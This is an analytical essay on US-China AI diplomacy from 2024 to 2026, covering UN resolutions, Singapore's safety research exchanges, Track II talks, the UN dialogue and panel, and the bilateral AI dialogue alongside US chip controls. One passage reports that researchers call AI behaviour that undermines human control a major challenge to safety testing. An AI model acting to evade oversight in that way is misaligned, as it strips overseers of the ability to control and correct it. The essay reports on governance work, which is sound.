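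The resolution also gave the UN a narrower role than China had said it wanted. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said his government wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). But in the resolution, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which is a much older and less contentious idea. This comparison shows how far the final text fell short of Beijing's stated positions, but not why. The American negotiators may have removed stronger language, or the Chinese may have left it out from the start to win a large majority.

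### Two agendas with two signatures

The two governments' explanations make it hard to call either resolution jointly owned. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the American mission, said that the negotiations had kept the Chinese text in line with the approach Washington set out in March. Xinhua wrote that the same text "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's Initiative. Each government presented the Chinese resolution as an extension of its own agenda rather than as something the two had made together.

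Control of the agenda supports the same conclusion. Washington chose the subject of the first resolution and led the negotiations on it, and Beijing did the same for the second. They set up no shared staff to follow up on either. Each side influenced the other's text, as the American official's remark about edits shows, but that influence came from being able to decline to co-sponsor or to demand a vote. A co-convener can also put a topic on the agenda that the other side would rather avoid.

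A single text with both governments as main sponsors would have been harder to write, because they would have had to decide whether an export ban on advanced chips was compatible with a "non-discriminatory business environment". With two texts, they could leave the question open, and they disagreed about it in public on the day of the adoption. Fu told reporters that China was "very appreciative of the positive role" the United States had played, but he criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said that an inclusive business environment was important and that "we don't think the actions taken by the US align with that principle".

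China was using the resolution against the United States within hours of the American endorsement. This was reasonable of Fu, and probably one reason Beijing wanted the endorsement. But an American official watching the press conference would have learned that endorsing a Chinese text gives China an argument, and might have been slower to endorse the next one. The endorsement also did not soften the policy Fu was complaining about, and Washington tightened its chip controls again that December.

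The Chinese mission negotiated the March text, won most of its edits and chose to support the result, which should have eased Beijing's suspicion of American motives somewhat. But an official in Beijing could not conclude much about future proposals, because China would probably have signed a text this mild even if the Americans wanted to contain it. A proposal to cap training runs or delay the release of open models would be a real test of those motives, and neither resolution included anything close to that.

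On the uptake scale, co-sponsorship counts as signing. The American definition in China's draft is only a weak example of the next step, repetition, because UN diplomats habitually reuse language the Assembly has already approved, and doing so here also helped win an American signature. The same definition in a regulation Beijing wrote for its own companies would be better evidence. Neither resolution is evidence of the highest step, because both are non-binding and China could comply without giving anything up.

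Both governments also agreed to leave military AI out of the resolutions, though a mistake there could be most dangerous to both. The American representative hoped that the March negotiations would serve as a model for talks on military uses. Fu said in July that China broadly supported a plan by some other countries for a resolution on military AI.

### Washington's objections before Trump

The two governments disagreed about what the UN should do next, even as they endorsed each other's resolutions. In April 2024, between the two resolutions, the Biden administration circulated a confidential paper to other governments. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), an article on the development news site Devex, describes the paper. The UN's advisory body had proposed a scientific panel, a global fund with $10 billion to start and a small AI office. The administration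 called new panels, funds or other mechanisms "premature". It wanted existing agencies to do the work and warned other governments not to read the March resolution as a call for new ones. It also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions.

A Chinese diplomat had said earlier that month that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance". Beijing and Washington therefore held opposite views on the UN's role throughout the period when they backed each other's resolutions, and the July resolution avoided the question. The Biden administration later gave some ground. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, committing to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI within the UN.

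The Trump administration was openly hostile to this work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and were increasingly subject to Chinese influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. A government with that strategy has less use for UN resolutions, and so less reason to trade support for them with a rival.

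Yet the administration did not block the panel at first. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting the terms for the panel and the dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations, so neither Washington nor Beijing was asking for the other's endorsement. At the same meeting, the American delegation demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only delegation to vote against it. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no such demand on the AI resolution. China's position came through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, whose speaker supported the outcome and asked for more capacity-building.

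Six months later the American position had hardened. In February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members, the American delegate requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Paraguay, Tunisia and Ukraine had all co-sponsored the American resolution in 2024. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). China's delegate then asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", a priority China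 had written into its own resolution.

### How much depended on the administration

China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and that exchange probably depended on who governed in Washington. The Biden administration wanted broad support for its own text, so China had its support to offer, and refusing China's text four months later would have been awkward for the Americans. The administration that demanded the 2026 vote seems very unlikely to co-sponsor a Chinese resolution supporting a central role for the UN, even in development. But that vote concerned a UN body that other countries had designed, so it is only indirect evidence of how Washington would treat a Chinese draft.

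American resistance to new UN institutions for AI depended much less on the administration. Biden's diplomats expressed it privately and then accepted a compromise, while Trump's allowed the panel to be created but later voted against appointing its members. China, by contrast, consistently supported a larger role for the UN and more help for developing countries over the same period. Both suited its interests, so its consistency doesn't show that it had become less suspicious of American safety proposals.

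The Trump administration was hostile to the UN but open to some talks with China. Trump agreed to the new government dialogue with Xi three months after the vote.

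## What happens to the agenda when a third party hosts?

The UN's dialogue on AI is one of several forums where a third party sets the terms for China and the West to discuss AI risks. Singapore has hosted two scientific meetings on AI safety, and a private mediator brought American companies and Chinese experts together in Geneva. An outside host sends the invitations but has much less control over who writes the text, because it needs experts, and most of the people who know advanced AI well work in China or the West.

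### Singapore's scientific exchanges

Singapore's government held an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and another in May 2026. More than 100 people attended each, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Their task was to agree on the most important problems in AI safety research, and they published the results as the Singapore Consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who worked on it, and the 2025 edition (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025) has a similar list. The table counts these people by employer and classifies Concordia AI as Chinese because it is based in Beijing.

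| Role | The West | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning committee, 2025 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Steering committee, 2026 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Writing coordinators, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing coordinators, 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Secretariat, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua sat on the first committee. Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI joined them on the second. Oskar Galeev, one of the three lead writers in 2026, also came from Concordia AI.

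The people who drafted the text may have mattered more than the committee. In 2025 the committee prepared a first draft, circulated it to everyone at the meeting and revised it over several rounds. Singapore's digital minister thanked its members for "shaping our programme" in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025). In 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, drafting started from the 2025 text, and an updated version went to the committee and the participants for comment. The 2026 committee, which was larger, therefore seems to have reviewed a draft that others wrote.

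Singapore's arrangement gives a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, a formal part in the staff work, which no Chinese organisation has at IDAIS. In that respect, the neutrally hosted meeting is more jointly run than IDAIS, which Chinese and Western scientists convene together. But Singapore called the meeting and supplied four of the seven secretariat staff, and Concordia AI is a private organisation that can't speak for a Chinese ministry.

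A host outside both countries can invite people whom an American organiser might avoid. A researcher from BAAI took part in April 2025, when BAAI was already on the US Entity List. But BAAI was missing from the IDAIS signatories that July. An employee of Huawei, which is also on the Entity List, contributed in 2026.

The 2025 edition lists nobody from a leading Chinese AI company. The 2026 edition included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but still nobody from DeepSeek or Tencent.

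Everyone contributed as an individual, but the Chinese government had closer ties to the 2026 meeting than the US government did. Two contributors came from CAICT, the research body under China's industry ministry. Neither edition lists anyone from the US federal government, although both list people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes.

### What Singapore's experts left out

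Both editions exclude research on AI policy, so they do not cover export controls or the question of whom a limit on AI would slow down. The contributors concentrate on technical work and mark some of it as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that rivals could share it with little competitive disadvantage. For example, companies and countries could pool reports of serious AI accidents, as competing aircraft manufacturers do.

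The sections on hardware still raised political issues. The 2025 edition recommends "gathering intelligence to monitor the distribution of AI hardware, both legal and illegal". Because the US restricts chip exports, smuggled chips are the obvious example of illegal distribution, and a Chinese official could easily read this as asking scientists to help enforce American controls.

The 2026 edition drops "gathering intelligence" but keeps "both legal and illegal". It also describes "confidential computing", in which the company that owns the chips can't see what a customer is running unless the customer chooses to share proof. Bengio and colleagues now call hardware-based monitoring an area of mutual interest, because it could let countries check each other's promises without exposing company secrets. This is close to what Cai wanted when she warned against intrusive audits of model weights.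 Concordia AI's writers may have asked for the changes, but the organisers haven't published the earlier drafts, and a Western editor could have made the same choices.

A technical agenda can soften a proposal that would burden China, as it did with open-weight models. The 2026 contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and they make open-weight safety a priority. They ask for research into filtering dangerous material out of training data and into safeguards that users can't easily remove, whereas the London IDAIS group wanted to delay the release of some models. An Alibaba employee can support the research without accepting that Alibaba should delay its own releases.

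IMDA, Singapore's host agency, says in *International Scientific Exchange 2026* that it updated the agenda because models have become more capable, AI agents have spread, and misuse such as scams and cyberattacks has grown. The new edition adds a fourth heading, on how society can prepare for AI accidents and recover from them. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks and compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

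Catastrophic risk remained in the text from 2025 to 2026. In 2025 the contributors reported a broad consensus that AI was not yet capable enough to escape human control. In 2026 they wrote that AI behaviour that undermines control was "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and they wanted clear red lines for it. These two editions suggest that a neutral host can keep extreme risk on the agenda if it invites mostly people who already care about it.

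The word "consensus" overstates how much the contributors agreed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone agreed on how to rank the priorities, that the text was drafted in English, and that the contributors came from only some parts of the world. It is much easier to agree on a list of worthwhile research than on what to do first, and harder still to agree on what to stop.

Singapore has also tried to present the work to governments. According to the *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* from MDDI, the country's digital ministry, technical experts presented the three research areas from the 2025 edition to officials, who recognised the exchange as a useful channel. There is no public evidence of a Chinese ministry adopting the Consensus's wording, so the Consensus has reached at most the second step on the uptake scale, and only through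 individuals.

### A private mediator in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that American AI companies and Chinese experts had met twice in Geneva, in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics* summarises the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts. Cohere is Canadian, although the press counted it as American. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and from state institutions, and the governments knew about the talks.

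The Shaikh Group, a mediation body that specialises in conflict regions such as the Middle East, organised the meeting. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. DailyAI adds that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

The two sides were badly matched. The Americans and Canadians worked for companies that train advanced models and could have changed how they did it, while their Chinese counterparts could advise the government but did not run the laboratories. The same gap appeared at IDAIS, so it probably reflects who was willing to travel from China more than the Shaikh Group's preferences.

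Participants said they also discussed the technology's risks and encouraged investment in safety research. Nobody outside the talks knows who chose those topics, and the participants issued no joint text. Because the talks were private, refusing to take part carried little risk. If ByteDance turned the Shaikh Group down, hardly anyone would have heard, so its refusal could not add to suspicion as a public one might.

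Secret talks, however, can't reassure people who don't know about them. An industry ministry official who learned of the meetings from a British newspaper might have become more suspicious of the Chinese participants, even though someone in Beijing had been told.

Other private hosts publish a little more. In December 2025, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) held a Track II meeting in Vienna for American and Chinese experts to discuss collaboration on AI and nuclear energy, a fairly uncontroversial topic (GCSP, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, 2026). The centre issued a chair's summary, which lets a host report a discussion without asking anyone to sign. One of its partners was an institute in Monterey, California, and the centre names no Chinese partner.

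### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN gave its agenda to diplomats from two small countries. In October 2025, the President of the General Assembly appointed Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The six months of consultations that followed drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

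Most governments have good reasons for that ranking. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the UN's telecommunications agency showing that more than 150 countries have none of the major computing hubs that AI depends on. A minister from one of those countries has little reason to debate limits on large training runs, because nobody there can carry out such a run.

When the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Safety had its own session, but the recurring themes CADE identifies in the co-chairs' summary are the gap between rich and poor countries, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation.

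The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". That is still more than might be expected from a government that had called the dialogue an overreach five months earlier. Sending one adviser to a UN meeting did not commit Washington to anything, and sending anyone to a meeting that Beijing had helped to convene would have been harder.

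Participants in the dialogue don't negotiate a text. Under the resolution that created it, governments and others meet to share experience, so the co-chairs draft a summary in their own names and no state has to accept the wording. This makes taking part less risky for a suspicious government, since an American proposal can't become a rule there. It also means that China's attendance doesn't show whether it would accept such a rule.

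The staff work between meetings also leans towards development. The dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. UN agencies have instructions to map AI training and fellowship programmes and report back to the dialogue. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, on the second afternoon they launched an online hub for this work and counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, though only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body.

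A Chinese official would probably find this agenda reassuring, partly because it resembles the one China has promoted at the UN for years, but mainly because so little of it covers the difficult subject. The official would leave with no new reason to believe that a cap on training runs was fair to China.

China can also bring its own proposals to a UN meeting it does not control. At a UN summit on AI that began in Geneva as the dialogue was ending, CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. This is a useful sign of Chinese interest in safety, though evaluation covers performance as well as danger.

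### A scientific panel that won't recommend

The dialogue takes its evidence from the UN's scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel's first report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. It also warned that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on.

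Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because, they argued, these would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. This protects the panel from the charge that it is writing rules for China, but it also means the scientists won't propose a limit on training runs. The UN dialogue can't negotiate one, so a government would have to take the idea to another forum. As with the climate panel, agreed science may make the problem harder to deny without settling who should bear the burden of addressing it.

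The panel declines to make recommendations but has still drawn criticism. On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in the title of a Tech Policy Press article that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". For Chinese readers, one obvious question about independence is Bengio's role. He convenes IDAIS, sits on Singapore's steering committee and led the International AI Safety Report, from which Singapore's writers took much of their material. He is widely respected in China, and the UN panel has members from all five UN regions. But someone in Beijing who thinks his circle exaggerates the danger would also find him at the head of the neutral body.

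The panel may still be the UN's best means of keeping risk on the agenda. In a private discussion that July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some policy experts said the panel's report had extended the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue is currently authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Before then, the panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work, but none specifically on loss of control.

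### What the hosts want

The strongest argument for a neutral host concerns invitations. Because neither Washington nor Beijing chooses the guests, either can accept without doing the other a favour or decline without insulting it. That seems to have helped in practice. Huawei and OpenAI staff contributed to the same document in Singapore, and an American administration hostile to UN work on AI still sent someone to Geneva. But because a government gives up almost nothing by attending, its rival's officials learn little from its attendance about whether to trust it.

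Hosts also have their own plans. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo said that Singapore wanted to become a leading AI hub. She said it would compete on trust because it could not outspend the largest countries, and she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried that small countries would come to depend on AI systems that they do not control and cannot fully inspect.

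By Kydd's reasoning, this makes Singapore a better host than a country with no stake in AI. Singapore also has a reputation to protect. *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026) notes that Singapore became the convener of the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago and that the group still has about 108 members.

But a country that wants AI companies to build research centres there is unlikely to press for measures that slow them down. Teo asked companies to be responsible and transparent, and presented safety as a way to speed up the use of AI by increasing confidence in it. The 2026 Consensus similarly describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and says the companion report meets a need from industry. The host's interests may have shaped that emphasis, but agents had also become the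 industry's main product by then, so the experts might have chosen the topic anyway.

A third-party host may be closer to one side than the other. Singapore has taken care to keep its relationships with both the United States and China. In her 2025 remarks, Teo mentioned Singapore's work with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance and a digital policy dialogue with China that covered AI safety. In her 2026 speech, though, she promised to work with "like-minded countries", a phrase that many Chinese officials associate with American coalitions.

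The UN's co-chairs were more exposed on this point. In late June 2026, less than two weeks before López opened the dialogue, El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The EU, to which Estonia belongs, joined at the same summit. López and Tammsaar were acting for the UN, and nothing suggests that they favoured Washington. But Pax Silica resembles the "exclusive groups" that Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes, so a suspicious official could easily cite these memberships as a sign of American influence over the chairs.

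Breadth may be the more serious weakness. Singapore chose about 100 people who work on AI safety and got a detailed text on the subject. The UN has to listen to every member, and its members mostly want computing power and training. Camelli and de Mooij, who support a leading role for the UN, proposed six goals for the dialogue, only one of which concerned the safety of the most advanced models. They also warned that the major powers would treat the dialogue as a contest for influence over standards and institutions.

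Tanner and colleagues describe experts who doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that September unless China and the United States first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. If the experts are right, a neutral host can build on an existing understanding between the two governments but can't easily create one.

### China as host and owner

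China supplied both the idea and the host for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders later that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members.

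The agreement calls WAICO an independent organisation, promises "extensive consultation and joint contribution", and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing, but no Western countries and few African ones signed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the launch more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

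A Chinese official has no reason to suspect WAICO of trying to contain China, but only because the United States, home to most of the world's leading AI companies, is not a member. If WAICO adopted a strict limit on training runs, no American laboratory would have to respond. Americans would also suspect that a body in Shanghai was trying to bind their companies while Chinese ones caught up.

Pax Silica has the same problem in reverse. China was not among its 24 signatories after its June summit, and some of the experts feared that the two groups together would encourage people to see AI governance as a choice between blocs. Kazakhstan joined both within a month. Its government apparently saw no need to choose and wanted whatever chips, training and models either side would offer.

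## Did joint government talks quiet the suspicion of containment?

Talks between the American and Chinese governments are the hardest test of co-convening. Each government chooses its own officials and topics, so neither can say that the other, or a third country, wrote the agenda. But the United States also decides which advanced chips China may buy, so a wary official in Beijing can compare what the Americans propose in the meeting with what they do outside it.

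### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first government talks devoted to AI risk took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. Switzerland provided only the location. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with two Americans, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department.

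The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and the misuse of AI, including by China. They told reporters beforehand that their controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. The Chinese wanted to discuss risk too, but they also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and they brought up the export controls anyway. Beijing reported afterward that its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, but Washington did not mention the objection in its own account of the meeting.

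Convening the talks jointly gave China a place to complain about the effect of American policy, but no way to get an answer. Either side could raise a topic but could not make the other negotiate over it. The two governments issued no joint text and announced no date for a second meeting.

Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy for its own arsenal in 2022. China had called for human control of AI in general but had not publicly made this specific commitment, so the statement added to its position. But the commitment required little of China, since nobody has shown that it planned to let a machine launch its missiles, and the leaders did not agree on a way to check compliance.

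The statement did not affect the dispute over chip controls. At the same meeting, Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence" approach, the Biden administration's term for strict controls on a few technologies. Sixteen days later, Washington tightened the controls again.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, several former American officials defended the idea, arguing that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The argument was a sensible one for American sceptics, but it would have given a Chinese security official who read it a new reason for suspicion. An equal say over the agenda would not remove that reason, because people reveal things simply by discussing them.

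The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson placed it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side of that mechanism. Finance and trade officials were now in charge of the subject, which diplomats and security officials had handled in the Geneva talks.

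The change helps with suspicious officials because few people in Beijing could think He Lifeng too friendly to the West. He has spent much of his time arguing with Washington about tariffs and export controls. Under the earlier calculation about lending a name, acceptance by a co-owner like him lowers suspicion most. He can also raise both chips and AI safety with the same Americans. The disadvantage is that AI safety becomes one of many bargaining items, and a government might hold back on safety to get a better deal on soybeans.

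Bessent doesn't control the chip rules, either. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department does, and the two men had publicly disagreed about chip restrictions. An American co-chair can be sincere about a shared agenda while another department does what China most objects to.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

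| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

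Most of this is plainly one negotiated text with the names changed. Each government put itself first, which is normal in diplomacy. The choice between "super intelligence" and "AI" is more revealing. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but Trump prefers the term for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it. China's list doesn't mention this agreement, and its item on the technology uses "AI".

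Chinese officials may have used Trump's phrase during the talks out of politeness and seen no reason to adopt it at home. The difference in wording did little harm, but it shows that the two governments shared only limited ownership of the dialogue. They agreed on what to do without settling what to call it, and each told its public that the dialogue was about a different subject.

The missing details are a more serious problem. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

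The agreement also did not require Washington to restrain itself. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What each side wanted from November

A person involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked social media account, that the Chinese negotiators had run short of time in New York and left the specifics for the next round. The account's article on the November dialogue, republished by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, proposed three topics.

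The first proposal was for the two countries to agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second was that they then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a party that fails to report. The third was to make AI governance part of the wider relationship between the two countries, with China participating fully and other countries getting a hearing.

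This is perhaps the closest thing to visible evidence of a change in suspicion, because Yuyuan Tantian had also warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Here it described cooperation as more likely than a few months earlier, and it wanted consequences for breaking the reporting rules. But an account so close to the state tends to follow official policy. Its tone may have softened because Xi had just been to the White House, and would presumably harden again if relations worsened.

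At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", the Straits Times reports. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both sides to put cooperation first and manage their disagreements, according to Phoenix TV's report on Bessent's plans for "super intelligence" talks (2026).

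The two agendas overlap on incidents, and both are close to what Cai said she could accept. Neither includes a cap on training runs or a delay for open-weight models. The two governments had found AI safety topics that require little sacrifice from either of them. That is a reasonable place to start, but a poor test of whether China believes a proposal that requires a large sacrifice is fair.

### The chip rule of 16 November

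Three days before the leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on what it called "remote access to American super intelligence technology". Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in foreign data centres, and the rule was meant to stop this. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would need American licences to receive advanced chips.

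Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China must also obtain a licence within 90 days or face further limits, according to Sputnik's report on the Chinese response (2026). US officials will decide each application separately. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold for certain access of 12 million TPP (total processing performance), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The largest AI companies train their models on many tens of thousands of chips.

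The rule therefore works much like a limit on large training runs that applies only to one side. An American company could rent the same building in Malaysia without facing such a limit. A Chinese official would expect this kind of compute limit, more than any other, to slow China down, and Washington imposed it alone while a joint dialogue on AI was under way.

The chip dispute also affects neutral hosting, because Washington described Singapore as one of five countries with a high risk of chips being illegally diverted to China. A Chinese official who had thought of Singapore as neutral would now see its data centres applying for American permission to serve Chinese customers. That doesn't make Singapore a partner in containment, since it is also a target of the rule, but it shows that a neutral host can't keep the dispute out of its own territory.

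On a video call reported on 7 November, He Lifeng told Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, that Beijing had serious concerns about recent American trade restrictions, according to a headline listed with Yicai's report on a dialogue between political parties (2026). China could thus object to restrictions through the channel that had produced the AI dialogue, but, as in Geneva, it could not prevent a new one, which appeared nine days later.

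Beijing answered within a day. Xinhua quotes Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry calling the rule "typical economic coercion" and again accusing Washington of overstretching national security. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

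None of the eight items on China's September list mentions chips, so the charge of a broken promise is hard to support from the published text. But the list does commit both sides to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and a ministry can interpret those words very broadly. China's UN ambassador had similarly stretched the July 2024 resolution. So far, Beijing has found shared texts more useful for quoting against Washington than as a reason to stop suspecting it.

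Neither ministry called AI safety a pretext, though. They complained about chips, trade and coercion without mentioning the dialogue, although they could easily have linked the two.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November as planned. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used a different term for the technology for each president, so the naming question was unchanged since September. The account doesn't mention chips, though Xi asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns.

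The next day, Bessent announced a further agreement, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described it more narrowly, as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the broad version of the agreement but might not break the narrow one.

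Xinhua's account contains neither version. Xi's phrase about human control could cover military decisions, but China has used similar words about AI in general since 2023. The 2024 nuclear statement was firmer because both governments published it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

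BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", another phrase missing from the Chinese account. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed how to define it.

It is doubtful that the promised November round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and an American official could fairly count the leaders' conversation as the next exchange. But on 24 November, a picture caption in an article by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. As of 5 December, there was no public report of a separate session, its delegation heads, or any agreed text on risk levels or incident reports. The officials may have met privately or postponed the session. Abiri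 had already suggested that it cover what developers must do before they release a system.

### Survival or indifference

On a hopeful view, joint ownership of the talks passed a severe test in November. Beijing said it regarded the chip rule as hostile, yet three days after the rule appeared, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI risk. China had suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, over American arms sales to the island. This time it threatened countermeasures but did not suspend the AI dialogue. An official who believed that the AI talks were an American trap would have used the chip rule as an excuse to recommend ending them.

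Those earlier cases concerned Taiwan, which Beijing treats as more serious than chips. More importantly, Xi was unlikely to walk out in Shenzhen, because he was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies and could hardly cancel on his most important guest. The two presidents would have met even if nobody had proposed an AI dialogue. Joint ownership might instead have protected the working session on risk levels and incident reports, but there is no public trace of that meeting.

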